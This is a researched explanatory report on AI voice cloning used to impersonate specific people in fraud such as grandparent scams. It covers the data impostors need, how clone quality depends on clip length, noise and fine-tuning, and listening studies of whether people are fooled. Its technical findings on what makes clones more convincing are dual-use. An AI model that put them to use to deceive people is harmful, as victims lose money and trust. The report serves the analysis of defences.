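# How much personal data AI impersonation of a specific person requires, and whether limiting data or models prevents it

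## What does it take to impersonate a particular person with AI?

Targeted impersonation is the use of AI to pass as a specific real person to someone the impostor has chosen in advance. Software can now imitate a person's voice, face or writing style from samples. The same software has uses that few people object to, such as reading audiobooks or giving a voice back to patients who have lost theirs. Impostors can also use it for fraud, and how easily they can do so depends partly on how much data they must first collect about the person.

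In a March 2023 alert, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer fraud, described a scam call in which a grandparent hears what sounds like a panicked grandson. He says he has crashed the car, is under arrest and needs money. According to the agency, the caller needs only a voice-cloning program and a short clip of the grandson speaking, perhaps from something he posted online. The scam takes more than a cloned voice, however. In *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, the FTC says that callers may know the victim's name and address from social media or a relative's hacked email, that they sometimes simply guess, and that they count on the victim to pay before checking the story.

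The call therefore has five inputs:

- Likeness data: recordings, pictures or writing from which software can copy a person's voice, face or style. Here it is the clip of the grandson.
- Context data: facts that make the false approach plausible, such as relatives, colleagues, phone numbers, travel and current projects. Here it is the grandson's name, and the fact that this particular household has a grandson who drives.
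- A route to the recipient, the person whom the impostor wants to deceive. A phone number is enough for a call, while a fake meeting needs an invitation that the recipient will accept.
- A capable model, meaning one that can turn the likeness data into new speech, video or text of sufficient quality, in the right language and fast enough for the occasion.
- A recipient who does not check, for instance by ringing the grandson back on a number the family already has.

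Likeness data and context data often come from different places. The grandson's voice may be in a video on his own account, while his grandmother's address is in a leaked customer database. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), a report on a newer FTC warning, mentions social media as a way to find out where family members live. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity, described an attack on her boyfriend by fraudsters who had pieced together personal details from data breaches, which would have remained available even if a video had been taken down.

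Much AI-assisted fraud is not targeted impersonation. A mass scam sends much the same message to thousands of people, and the sender need not know anything about them, because a few replies are enough to make it profitable. A fake celebrity advertisement does copy a real person, but footage of the celebrity is plentiful, and the ad reaches whoever scrolls past, so the impostor doesn't have to imitate a personal relationship with the viewer. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) groups cloned voices, fake video endorsements and wider messaging together, so its figure of more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI is not a count of targeted impersonations. The two kinds of fraud can also overlap, as when a caller dials numbers in bulk, says "Grandpa?" and waits for the victim to supply a name. This is a mass scam that uses the script of a targeted one, and it requires no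 data about anybody.

### How a model copies someone from a small sample

In 2018, speech synthesis systems with many voices typically used tens of minutes of recordings from each speaker. That year, Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google reduced this to a few seconds in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* by separating what all speakers have in common from what distinguishes one of them.

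Their system had three networks. The first, called the speaker encoder, was trained on 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people to give similar outputs for two recordings of the same person and different outputs for recordings of two different people. It turned any clip into a list of 256 numbers that represented the speaker's voice. The second network took a text and one of these lists and produced a spectrogram, a chart of sound frequencies over time, of the text spoken in that voice. The third turned the spectrogram into audio. To copy a new person's voice, the researchers ran a clip of about five seconds through the encoder and passed the resulting numbers to the second network. They did not have to change the model, because it could already pronounce English words and join them into sentences, and the clip only had to supply the characteristics of the new voice.

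Synthetic speech resembled the real speaker more closely when the encoder was trained on more people. Jia and colleagues asked raters to score this resemblance from 1 to 5, using speakers whose voices had not been used to train the system. With an encoder trained on 1,200 people the score was 2.23, and with 18,000 people it was 3.03. That comparison is imperfect because the smallest encoders also had a simpler design, but among encoders of the same design the score still rose from 2.43 at 2,400 people to 3.03 at 18,000. The largest set of recordings also came from a different source, so the number of people may not explain the whole gain. Two real recordings of one person scored 4.33 on the same test, and the researchers concluded that nobody would confuse their copies with the real speaker.

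Eight years later, the pattern is the same at a much larger scale. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 6.1 million hours of speech. It can represent a new speaker's voice with 192 numbers and generate speech in real time on a phone or laptop. The model is open-weight, so anybody can download its parameters and run it without the maker's control. Most of the data behind a voice clone now comes from strangers, and only a few seconds come from the person copied. This is the main reason that limiting recordings of oneself protects less than it once did.

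Zero-shot cloning copies a person from a sample supplied at the time of use, without further training of the model. The sample is a short recording called the reference clip. Fine-tuning instead trains the model further on one person's data, so that its parameters shift towards that person, and it usually needs more data. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial Turkish speech system that can make a zero-shot clone from 3 to 30 seconds of speech, or a closer, fine-tuned clone from one to five minutes.

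*Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared fine-tuning a model on a person's speech with inferring the voice directly from the samples. Fine-tuning gave speech that was slightly more natural and more similar to the person's, but direct inference took far less time and memory. Jia and colleagues attributed the difference in quality to the short list of numbers that direct inference uses to represent a voice. The list can hold only limited information about a person, so a longer recording soon stops helping, and a closer match requires adapting the model itself. An impostor with an hour of somebody's speech may therefore gain little from it without fine-tuning. The extra training is not much of an obstacle, since Saygili and colleagues report that it takes about two minutes on one data-center chip.

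Writing can be imitated by a similar quick method called few-shot prompting, in which a user gives a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) a few examples of someone's writing and asks it to write in the same way. Again, the model isn't retrained. It has already learned grammar and the conventions of a business email from a vast number of other writers, so the examples need only supply this person's habits. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025), a survey of the field, likens the way the speech model VALL-E works from a sound prompt to the way the language model GPT-3 picks up a task from examples in its input. However, in the voice literature it surveys, "few-shot cloning" means fine-tuning on anything from a few seconds to five minutes of audio, whereas few-shot prompting involves no training.

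### The scarcest input

The data threshold is the smallest amount of data with which a given model can imitate a person well enough for a given purpose. A better model lowers the threshold, and a more demanding purpose raises it. The other inputs also have required levels, even if nobody can express them in seconds. The impostor must know enough about the family, have a number that somebody answers, and reach a person who will not hang up and check. An attack is feasible only if every input reaches its level, so ten hours of recordings are useless to a caller who doesn't know whom to call. The input that is scarcest relative to what the attack requires sets the limit, and adding more of the others doesn't help.

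The scarcest input varies from victim to victim. Suppose the chief executive of an engineering company has given forty hours of interviews, all of them online, and an impostor wants a clerk in the accounts department to pay a false invoice in her name. Removing half of the interviews would still leave far more data than any plausible threshold for copying her likeness. The impostor may instead lack the name of the clerk who can release such a sum, a current deal that would explain the hurry, and some idea of how the chief executive normally gives instructions. If the company confirms every large payment by calling a number on file, the impostor also needs a clerk careless enough to skip the call, however much video is available.

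Suppose a hospital porter's voice appears online only once, for ten seconds, in a friend's wedding video with music playing, and an impostor wants to trick the porter's father into sending money. The context data is easy to find, since the porter's relatives post about each other constantly and his father's number is in an old directory. The audio is harder to use. Ten seconds is more than some current systems need, but the music is a problem. *MimicLM* (2026), a system that imitates a voice from three seconds of audio, depends on clean recordings. Its developers consider this a partial natural barrier to misuse but advise against relying on it. Deleting the wedding video might therefore stop this attack.

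Limiting data might also only delay impersonation. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, a study of harms from synthetic voices, note that recordings of public figures are often available online. An impostor who wanted the porter's voice would have to get it some other way, and one member of the public in the study worried that remote job interviews might be a cover for harvesting voices. If next year's model can handle music in a recording, the porter's ten seconds will be enough without anyone learning anything new about him.

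### What counts as good enough

The required levels also depend on one another, so the data threshold is harder to pin down than a figure in seconds suggests. Emily Wu, an attorney at the FTC, describes callers in grandchild scams who speak softly or make up an excuse for sounding different. A good story can fool a frightened grandparent without any likeness data, as it did before voice cloning existed.

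The recipient matters most, because knowing the voice could make them either harder or easier to fool. Someone who knows a voice well should be harder to fool with a rough copy of it. But Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites research by Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, suggesting that people lower their guard when a voice has the timbre of someone they know. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger for a parent or a close colleague. *VIPBench* (2026), a benchmark, tests whether listeners accept a cloned voice as the same person, but its 100 speakers are all public figures, so it cannot show whether listeners treat the voices of private people in the same way. People who know the speaker can also notice unusual word choices. A reader commenting on the FTC's 2023 alert recalled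 a voicemail from a friend supposedly under arrest in Mexico, in which the voice seemed authentic but used expressions the friend never used.

How much an impersonator has to imitate depends on the channel. A text message requires no voice. A phone call requires only a voice, and the connection is often poor enough to hide some defects and excuse the rest. A video call requires a convincing face, voice and timing together. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, a participant pointed out that blind people, who cannot use visual checks, may depend on voice, which AI now imitates well.

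The data and model an impostor needs also depend on the length of the exchange. A voice clone has little to do if it only sobs and says two sentences before an accomplice takes the phone as a "lawyer" or a kidnapper. In the case Arshad reports, a mother in California heard only a few words in her daughter's voice before a man began giving orders. A ten-minute conversation requires a model that answers without awkward pauses. Clark and colleagues measured delays of under a second before speech begins, even on a phone, so speed alone no longer rules out live conversation. Longer conversations also require more context data, because each question from the recipient calls for another fact, and a lack of facts limits the impostor before the quality of the voice does. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth advises grandparents to ask things only the real grandchild would know, because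 most such scams "fall apart when challenged".

The five inputs suggest different places to intervene. Governments, companies and families could limit personal data, so that impostors find fewer recordings and facts. They could limit models by restricting who may release or use software that clones people, or by requiring a consent check, in which a cloning service asks for proof that the person copied has agreed. They could also make it normal for recipients to verify who is calling. Each measure helps only where it pushes some input below the level an attack requires, and inputs that are scarce for the porter are abundant for the chief executive. The central question is whether limiting data or limiting models would prevent more targeted impersonation, and how either compares with checking identity. The answer depends on how little material is now needed to imitate a person's voice, face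 and writing.

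## How much recorded speech does a voice clone need?

Current systems can speak new sentences in a person's voice from a few seconds of their speech. A longer clip usually gives a better copy, but the gains shrink quickly. Beyond about half a minute, more audio affects the copy's speaking style more than the sound of its voice.

### From a clip and a text to new speech

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confucius4-TTS*, describe a system that they developed at the Chinese company NetEase Youdao. It works in 14 languages and needs no transcript of the clip. The steps are:

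1. The system converts the clip into features that carry information about both the words and the speaker. A speaker encoder condenses these into a single list of 1,280 numbers.
2. A language model, similar in kind to those behind chatbots, receives this list together with the text. It predicts a sequence of codes, one after another, that represent successive short stretches of the new speech.
3. Another network starts from random noise and turns it in 25 small steps into a spectrogram that fits the codes. Here the system uses the clip twice more, once as a list of numbers from speaker-recognition software and once as a spectrogram, which keeps fine detail that a list of numbers loses.
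4. A vocoder, a network that converts spectrograms into audio, produces the sound.

The developers trained the system on about 500,000 hours of speech, using pairs of different recordings of the same person. The language model received one recording as its clip and had to predict the other. Because the words differed, the clip could help only with features of the person's speech that don't depend on the words.

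Timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different even when they say the same words at the same pitch, stays the same most reliably. The clip also supplies pitch and pace. *RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same people reading one passage normally, fast, slowly and in a high voice. Its model then generated the same four new sentences from each recording. Compared with speech cloned from normal readings, speech cloned from fast readings was 7% shorter and speech cloned from slow readings was 13.4% longer. High-pitched readings raised the clone's pitch by about six semitones, or half an octave.

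Voice clones can also reproduce recording conditions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, reported that their Microsoft system, VALL-E, could preserve the emotion and room echo of the clip. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, say that their model imitates the acoustic quirks of a recording, while some competing systems give every speaker a clean, studio-like sound. Models copy accents less reliably, because the result depends on their training data. Jia and colleagues trained their speaker encoder only on North American speech, which they said partly explained the loss of similarity on a set of mostly British speakers.

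A voice-cloning model fills in whatever the clip doesn't capture with what it learned from other people's speech, so in those respects the clone sounds roughly like them. A voicemail greeting, for example, captures its owner's timbre but probably not how she sounds when she is frightened.

### From hours to seconds

Building a synthetic voice once required dozens of hours of recordings from one speaker. Later systems needed tens of minutes, and in 2018 Jia and colleagues cloned voices from about five seconds of speech. On a set of clean recordings, raters scored the clones' similarity to the real speakers at 3.28 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for two real recordings of the same person. The clones had the right gender and pitch range but lost some of each speaker's rhythm and intonation.

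VALL-E can clone a voice from a three-second recording. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people, hundreds of times as much as earlier systems had used. It converts the recording into a sequence of codes, then continues the sequence to produce new speech. On one test set, listeners rated its output 0.93 points higher for similarity to the original speaker than output from the best earlier system for cloning voices not heard in training.

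The clip was only slightly shorter than in 2018, so the main advance was in what a model could do with a few seconds of speech. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), clones made from six-second clips of unfamiliar speakers reading audiobooks scored 4.07 for similarity, while real recordings scored 4.35, a gap of 0.28 points. In 2018 the gap for audiobook speakers was 1.30 points. The comparison is rough because the raters and methods differed, but the change is large.

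### What a similarity score measures

Most studies of clip length rely on a speaker similarity score, because software is cheaper than listeners. A speaker-recognition program converts each of two recordings into a list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The score is 1 if the directions are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes this score as one of two standard measures. The other is the word error rate, the percentage of words added, missing or changed when a speech recognizer transcribes the clone.

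A score of 0.7 in one paper may be no better than 0.5 in another. Mikheev and colleagues ran the same recordings through three speaker-recognition programs, which gave one cloning system scores of 0.678, 0.936 and 0.840. Another system ranked second of seven with one program and fifth with another. Scores also depend on the recording used for comparison. If researchers compare the clone with the clip it was made from, a model may score higher by reproducing that clip's echo. Ma and colleagues' study of clip length used a different recording of the same person, which is a harder test.

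There is also no general pass mark. Saygili and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.45 separated recordings of one person from recordings of different people, with about one error in 200 in each direction. In one comparison by Mikheev and colleagues, even the weakest cloning system scored 0.847. Saygili and colleagues also warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05, since instructing their model to speak in another style changed the score by far more.

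### How much a longer clip helps

Five studies from 2026 varied the length of the clip, but only Kumar and colleagues had people rate the results. Their crowd workers rated clones of speakers who were not in the training data. Mikheev and colleagues tested a model that generates video with sound, varying clip length and other settings over 82 runs. Ma and colleagues took one recording of each of 30 speakers, cut excerpts of four lengths from its start, and used each excerpt to clone the voice speaking the same four sentences. Saygili and colleagues tested four speakers with clips of 5 to 120 seconds. *RVCBench* (Liao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 11 cloning models under realistic conditions, compared how different models respond to longer clips.

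| Study | Measure | Results by clip length | Where the gains level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Listener ratings of similarity, out of 5 | 2 s: 3.87; 4 s: 3.94; 6 s: 4.02; 8 s: 4.03 | About 6 s |
| Mikheev and colleagues | Software scores | Sharp drop below 2 s on one program | About 4 s |
| Liao and colleagues | Software scores, several models | Fast gains over the first few seconds | About 8–12 s, later for stronger models |
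| Ma and colleagues | Software score | 3 s: 0.378; 6 s: 0.448; 12 s: 0.518; 24 s: 0.569 | Still rising at 24 s |
| Saygili and colleagues | Software score | 5 s: 0.56; 20–30 s: 0.64–0.67 | 20–30 s, then breakdown |

The numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows, and even comparisons within a row need care. In the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, strangers barely preferred the eight-second clip to the two-second one, and their ranges overlap, since the margin of error is about 0.1 either way.

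Ma and colleagues probably understate how much a short clip lowers the score. Their model also uses a conventional list of numbers describing the speaker, which they always computed from the 24-second recording, even in the three-second test. Their results still show diminishing returns from longer clips. The score rose by 0.07 from 3 to 6 seconds, by another 0.07 from 6 to 12 seconds, and by 0.05 from 12 to 24 seconds.

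### Why the gains stop at different lengths

One reason is how much information a model can take from the clip. Kumar and colleagues' system averages the whole clip into one list of numbers, and that average soon stops changing much as the clip gets longer. Ma and colleagues' model condenses the clip into eight lists, which may be why it was still improving at 24 seconds.

Mikheev and colleagues trained their model on clips of 1.2 to 4 seconds, so its plateau at four seconds may reflect the length of those clips rather than a property of human voices. They suspect that for clips under two seconds, the weak point is the speaker encoder rather than the model that generates the speech.

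A model's earlier training on speech also affects how closely its clone matches the speaker when the clip stays the same. Ma and colleagues compared two encoders of the same design, one that started training from random values and one that started as a copy of a network that could already generate speech. On one test set, clones made with the first had a similarity of 0.400, and clones made with the second had 0.530. That gain is nearly as large as the gain from lengthening the clip from 3 to 12 seconds with their final model. The two experiments used different test recordings, but they suggest that a better model can substantially reduce the amount of audio needed.

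The breakdown that Saygili and colleagues saw came from how their model handles long clips. The model can either continue a clip, as VALL-E does, or use it only as an example of the voice. When it continued clips of 20 seconds or more, it skipped about half of every text. When it used clips only as examples, it worked up to 30 seconds, but the character error rate was 47% at 60 seconds and 90% at 120 seconds. Other systems involve a similar choice. According to *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026), continuing the clip helps with rhythm, and not doing so slightly reduces similarity. The failures on long clips do not protect people with long recordings online, because an impersonator can use a short excerpt.

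There is therefore no single data threshold for the human voice.

### Longer recordings and fine-tuning

All of this mainly concerns timbre. A person's pauses, emphasis and intonation vary with the occasion, so a ten-second clip shows only one example of them. In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a model that takes up to 30 minutes of speech at the time of use, without further training on the speaker. It summarizes the speaker's general manner and also searches the recording for passages whose wording resembles the new sentence, because they found that people tend to say similarly worded sentences with similar rhythm and intonation. A longer recording is more likely to contain a useful match.

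In tests of this model with clips from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, the speaker similarity score stayed almost flat as the clips got longer. Speaking rate, emphasis and intonation came closer to those of the real speaker, and on most measures the match was closest at around ten minutes. Listeners also rated how closely the manner of speaking matched a real recording of the same sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The underlying model, with a ten-second clip, scored 2.94 in Chinese and 3.13 in English. The new model, with ten minutes, scored 3.53 in both languages. Part of that gain comes from the new model's additional training, not the longer clip, and only three people rated each recording.

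Fine-tuning used to be the main way to capture such habits. To compare it with their method, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the underlying model for each of 37 speakers, on an average of about 1.7 hours of speech. The copies scored better than the ten-second clone on every measure of rhythm and intonation. However, the share of wrong characters in Chinese rose from 0.73% to 1.78%, and the word error rate in English rose from 1.32% to 1.93%. The model that used ten minutes of audio without fine-tuning did better than the fine-tuned copies on six of eight measures of manner in each language, though some of the differences were small.

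Fine-tuning can also improve timbre, with much less audio. For four speakers, Saygili and colleagues raised the similarity score from about 0.65 with a short clip to 0.77 by fine-tuning on one to five minutes of speech. However, one speaker's model scored lower after training on 580 seconds of speech (0.68) than on 78 seconds (0.72). The researchers suspect that a good match between recording sessions mattered more than the amount of speech.

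Ten minutes of speech may therefore give an impostor most of the benefit of fine-tuning on hours of recordings. Someone with a podcast has published many times that amount, but many private people have not published that much.

### Noise, accent and language

Recordings that people post online are often noisier than laboratory clips. Liao and colleagues built *RVCBench*, which uses 225 speakers, to measure how this affects voice cloning. They added ten kinds of background noise to the clips, including the sounds of a cafeteria, a car and a kitchen. Many models then lost some of the detail that distinguishes a speaker, but about half of them still pronounced the words nearly as accurately as they had from clean clips. Other people talking over the speaker did more damage. It made every model's output less natural and less like the speaker, and the effect grew as the interfering speech got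 louder.

Background noise can also make a voice clone skip words. In tests by Saygili and colleagues, noise with about a sixteenth of the power of the speech made their model skip 29% to 49% of the words. But part of this problem comes from the software. In their tests of real-time speech, which included clips with echo, music or poor microphones, the share of skipped words fell from 21.9% to 1.7% after they stopped the model from continuing the clip and added automatic checks on its output. Mikheev and colleagues found that cleaning up a noisy recording before use also helped, although the same processing could slightly harm a clean one. The music in the hospital porter's wedding video is therefore an obstacle to cloning the porter's voice, but it may not remain one.

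Liao and colleagues compared the sound of cloned and real speech in 12 English accents. Clones of Indian accents were the most distorted, while Canadian and Australian accents were among the easiest to copy. The word error rate also varied with accent, and the pattern differed between models. The same few seconds of recorded speech may therefore produce a worse clone of one person than of another because of whose speech was in the training data.

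Quality dropped further when the speech was Chinese instead of English. Software that predicts how listeners would rate a recording gave most English clones around 4 out of 5 and Chinese clones between 2 and 3. The Chinese recordings also had a lower sampling rate, so language may not explain the whole drop. A clone can still resemble the speaker when it sounds poor. The best model's similarity score was 0.72 for Chinese speakers, compared with 0.60 for English audiobook readers.

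The clip and the new speech can also be in different languages, so an impostor no longer necessarily needs a recording in the language of the call. Mikheev and colleagues found that switching languages lowered similarity by about 0.05 on average. Similarity fell more for the compact model of Saygili and colleagues, whose Turkish speech from an English recording scored 0.41, compared with 0.64 for a model nearly five times its size. At NetEase, Wang and colleagues used clips in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean to generate Chinese or English speech, always in a different language from the clip. Their system's error rate averaged 3.73%.

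### Producing a clone and deceiving someone

A few seconds of speech are enough to produce a voice clone, but similarity scores only partly measure whether that clone can deceive someone. Speaker-recognition software is trained to give similar results for all recordings of one person, whatever the words, so it can accept a clone whose manner of speaking is wrong. People who know the speaker may notice the difference. In tests by Chen and colleagues, using ten minutes of audio improved the clone's manner of speaking but barely changed its similarity score.

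*Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that the usual overall similarity score misses short spans in which the voice changes during a long recording. Its researchers listened to the passages that scored worst on a finer measure and confirmed that the voice had become someone else's or severely distorted. On a phone call, one second of this might be enough to raise suspicion. Liao and colleagues also found that all the models they tested with long texts made more word errors as the text grew longer.

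Emotion is another weak point. *RVCBench* (Liao and colleagues) had the models read scripts from real fraudulent robocalls and used an AI system to judge whether the emotion in the voice fitted the words. The match was worse than for ordinary sentences and varied more between models, even though scam scripts usually express urgency or fear more openly. A frightened relative may judge a voice differently than an AI system does, but the result suggests that a clone with good timbre may still deliver a plea for help badly.

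A short exchange or a poor connection makes deception easier than the scores imply. Liao and colleagues found that simulating a phone line changed the sound of the clones more noticeably than most of the compression they tried. But a real caller's voice passes through the same kind of line, and the recipient compares what they hear with a memory of the voice rather than with a studio recording. Deceiving someone could therefore take more or less recorded speech than getting a good score, and only tests on human listeners can show which.

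This distinction affects how well people can protect themselves by posting less. From the porter's ten seconds of speech, an impostor could copy his timbre but little of his manner, so unless a longer recording appears, a brief call is a more plausible threat than a long conversation. The chief executive would have to remove more than 99% of her interviews to leave an impostor with less than ten minutes of speech, and the impostor would still have the few seconds needed to copy her timbre.

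## Do listeners take a cloned voice for the person it copies?

Strangers often take a cloned voice for the person it copies. In the largest test so far, they accepted a clone as the same person in 59% of cases, ten percentage points less often than they accepted two genuine recordings as the same person. Few experiments have tested listeners who knew the voice well, as the targets of scams that impersonate a relative do, and the results are mixed.

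### Sounding human and sounding like someone

Most listening experiments ask people to sort clips into real and AI-generated ones, which measures only whether a voice sounds human. A grandmother who hears "it's me" on the phone is usually deciding whether the caller is her grandson. The two judgments can differ, because a cloned voice can sound human but unlike the person it copies, or a little artificial but still recognizable, as a friend's voice is through a poor loudspeaker.

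*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes the largest experiment on whether fake speech sounds human, an online game in which 1,768 players judged clips one at a time as real or fake. Half the clips were real. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same share as in a similar game in 2021, but recognized only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%. Clips from commercial speech services were the hardest to catch, at 61.3%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine speech. The players had chosen to look for fakes, though, and people answering the phone at home may be much less suspicious.

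Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether voice clones sound more human than real voices. The clones came close but did not. According to Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone*, listeners judged clones to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard 16 short openings of fraudulent calls about bank accounts, taxes, lotteries and prizes. Half used two stock voices from a commercial speech service, and half were recordings of two people reading the same words. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human. Because the AI voices copied nobody in particular, the experiment didn't test impersonation of a specific person.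 The low score may also partly reflect the four voices used, and the human speakers read scripted "ums", which could have made them sound fake.

### Matching a clone to a real recording

In *VIPBench*, 1,290 listeners each heard a genuine recording of a public figure, then a second clip, and answered whether the same person was speaking in both. The second clip was genuine, a clone or a blend of two cloned voices. A commercial service made each clone from one excerpt of an interview or podcast, and the recordings averaged 11.6 seconds. The listeners made 124,876 judgments in all.

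Listeners rejected clones of the right person in 41% of cases, but they also rejected 31% of the pairs in which both recordings were genuine. A person's voice varies with mood, microphone and company, and listeners who don't know the person tend to mistake that variation for a different speaker. The 69% acceptance of genuine pairs is therefore the most that a perfect clone could be expected to reach in this test. Listeners also took two different people for one in 26% of cases, partly because the researchers had paired speakers of the same gender, age bracket and accent group. They accepted the clones in 59% of cases, about three-quarters of the way from 26% to 69%.

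Some of the remaining gap may come from what was said rather than from the voice, because the clones spoke sentences picked at random from podcast transcripts while the real speakers talked about their own lives and work. Results also varied widely across the clone pairs. Most listeners rejected the clone in 26% of them, and the vote was tied in another 16%. Some voices may clone better than others, but each pair had only about ten judgments, so chance explains part of the variation.

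Acceptance of the cloned voices fell gradually, with no sharp cutoff, as the researchers mixed in more of another person's voice. It was 55% with no mixing, 37% with a roughly even mix and 24% when almost nothing of the original speaker was left. A slightly worse clone therefore fools slightly fewer people, so any data threshold for deceiving strangers is a matter of probability.

Most of the listeners did not know the voices. After each pair, they chose the first speaker's name from four options or answered "I don't know", and in 78.4% of judgments they did not choose the right name. A random guess among the four names would be right a quarter of the time, so listeners probably knew the voice in even fewer than the remaining 21.6%.

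Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, ran a similar test with private individuals. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans, each from two of that person's recorded answers. Their 304 listeners, who did not know that any of the voices were artificial, accepted clones more readily than the listeners in *VIPBench* did.

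| Second clip, after a genuine recording of one person | "Same person" in *VIPBench* (average) | "Same person" in Barrington and colleagues (median listener) |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% | not tested |
| A different recording of that person | 69% | 100% |
| A clone of that person | 59% | 83% |
| A genuine recording of someone similar | 26% | 11% |
| A clone of someone else | 27% | 4% |

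The difference probably comes from the recordings. The Americans recorded all their answers for the same project, so two clips of one person are likely to share a room, a microphone and a mood. *VIPBench* used separate interviews, but when both clips came from a single recording, its listeners did nearly as well as those of Barrington and colleagues. Neither test is much like a phone call, in which the recipient can compare the voice only with a memory.

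Barrington and colleagues then asked another 300 people whether single clips were real or AI-generated. These listeners recognized 60.8% of the clones as artificial, so about four in ten clones passed as human even though people were listening for fakes. Listeners did better on longer clips. But in the identity test, longer clips made people more likely to answer "same person", for genuine and cloned pairs taken together. Hearing more of a voice may help people notice that it is artificial without making them doubt whose voice it is.

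### Listeners who know the voice

The porter's father has heard his son speak for decades, so we can learn little about him from the experiments with strangers. Research on natural speech gives a clearer picture of how well people know the voices of those close to them. For *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan recorded 16 couples who had been together for about five years on average. Each person then heard "um" and "mm" sounds lasting around 0.6 seconds and chose the speaker from three options. They recognized their partner 91.3% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a voice they had just learned in the experiment and 33% expected from guessing.

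The researchers also altered the pitch of recorded sentences and the apparent length of the speaker's vocal tract, which changes the timbre. Every step away from the original made people worse at recognizing their partner, while the same changes made little difference with less familiar voices. This suggests that a husband or wife remembers the voice precisely and might notice a clone that is slightly off. But even at the step where they did worst, people still picked their partner about 59% of the time. Somebody who knows a voice well is also used to hearing it hoarse, tired or distorted, and may attribute a clone's flaws to a cold. The experiment didn't include clones, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

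Two experiments did use clones of familiar people, but those people were celebrities. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025), 28 Spanish listeners judged whether interview clips were real or cloned. They were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected a larger difference because an earlier survey of 200 people had put accuracy at around 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones.

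In preliminary results from Lancaster University, listeners seemed to be worse at detecting clones of a more familiar voice. CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* reports that 120 listeners identified 63% of AI-generated clips of Donald Trump, compared with around 73% for Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. Hope McVean, the doctoral student who wrote the article, thinks a well-known voice reminds listeners of so much else about the person that they stop attending to the sound. One listener decided that a clip must be genuine because the speaker was an "idiot". McVean's explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only two speakers, and the Trump clones may just have been better. McVean planned to test relatives and friends next.

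People who know a politician only from television have limited familiarity with the voice. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* reports a study of pairs of people who knew each other, 47 of whom rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's. They rated the clones lower than the recordings, or at best equal, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. People who know a voice therefore seem to react to something that strangers miss. But the ratings measure impressions, and someone who finds a clone of a friend's voice a little less trustworthy might still believe that the friend is speaking.

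*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the study closest to an actual family scam. It recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair and had the other receive a scam call that appeared to come from that person's number. It found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. Participants thought it would work best in a family emergency. The study relied on interviews and reports no success rate. It also can't show how much the voice contributed, because the trusted number alone might have persuaded many of them.

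Little of this research concerns identity. *A barrier or a booster?* (2026), for example, tested how well listeners recognized emotions in Mandarin clones of familiar and unfamiliar voices. Familiarity made them more accurate only for happy speech. For fearful speech, the kind a kidnapping call relies on, accuracy did not differ significantly, and listeners responded faster to unfamiliar voices.

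None of these experiments measured how often an unsuspecting parent accepts a clone of their child, although most family fraud depends on that. The evidence applies better to a clerk who knows the chief executive mainly from company videos. That clerk is in much the same position as the listeners who knew a celebrity's voice, and familiarity gave those listeners little or no protection.

### A poor line, a short call and a frightened listener

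A phone line can hide a clone's flaws, but because it carries a narrower range of frequencies than a studio recording, it could also remove detail that relatives use to recognize each other. The large identity tests did not compare the same clones with and without a phone line, so its effect on recognition is unknown. According to PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*, listeners made out 67.5% of the words that clones spoke against background static, compared with 54.1% for the real speakers, but the experiment did not test whether listeners could tell whose voice it was. Listeners in the experiments of Barrington and colleagues often said they had relied on background noise as a clue, but it had no significant effect on how well they did.

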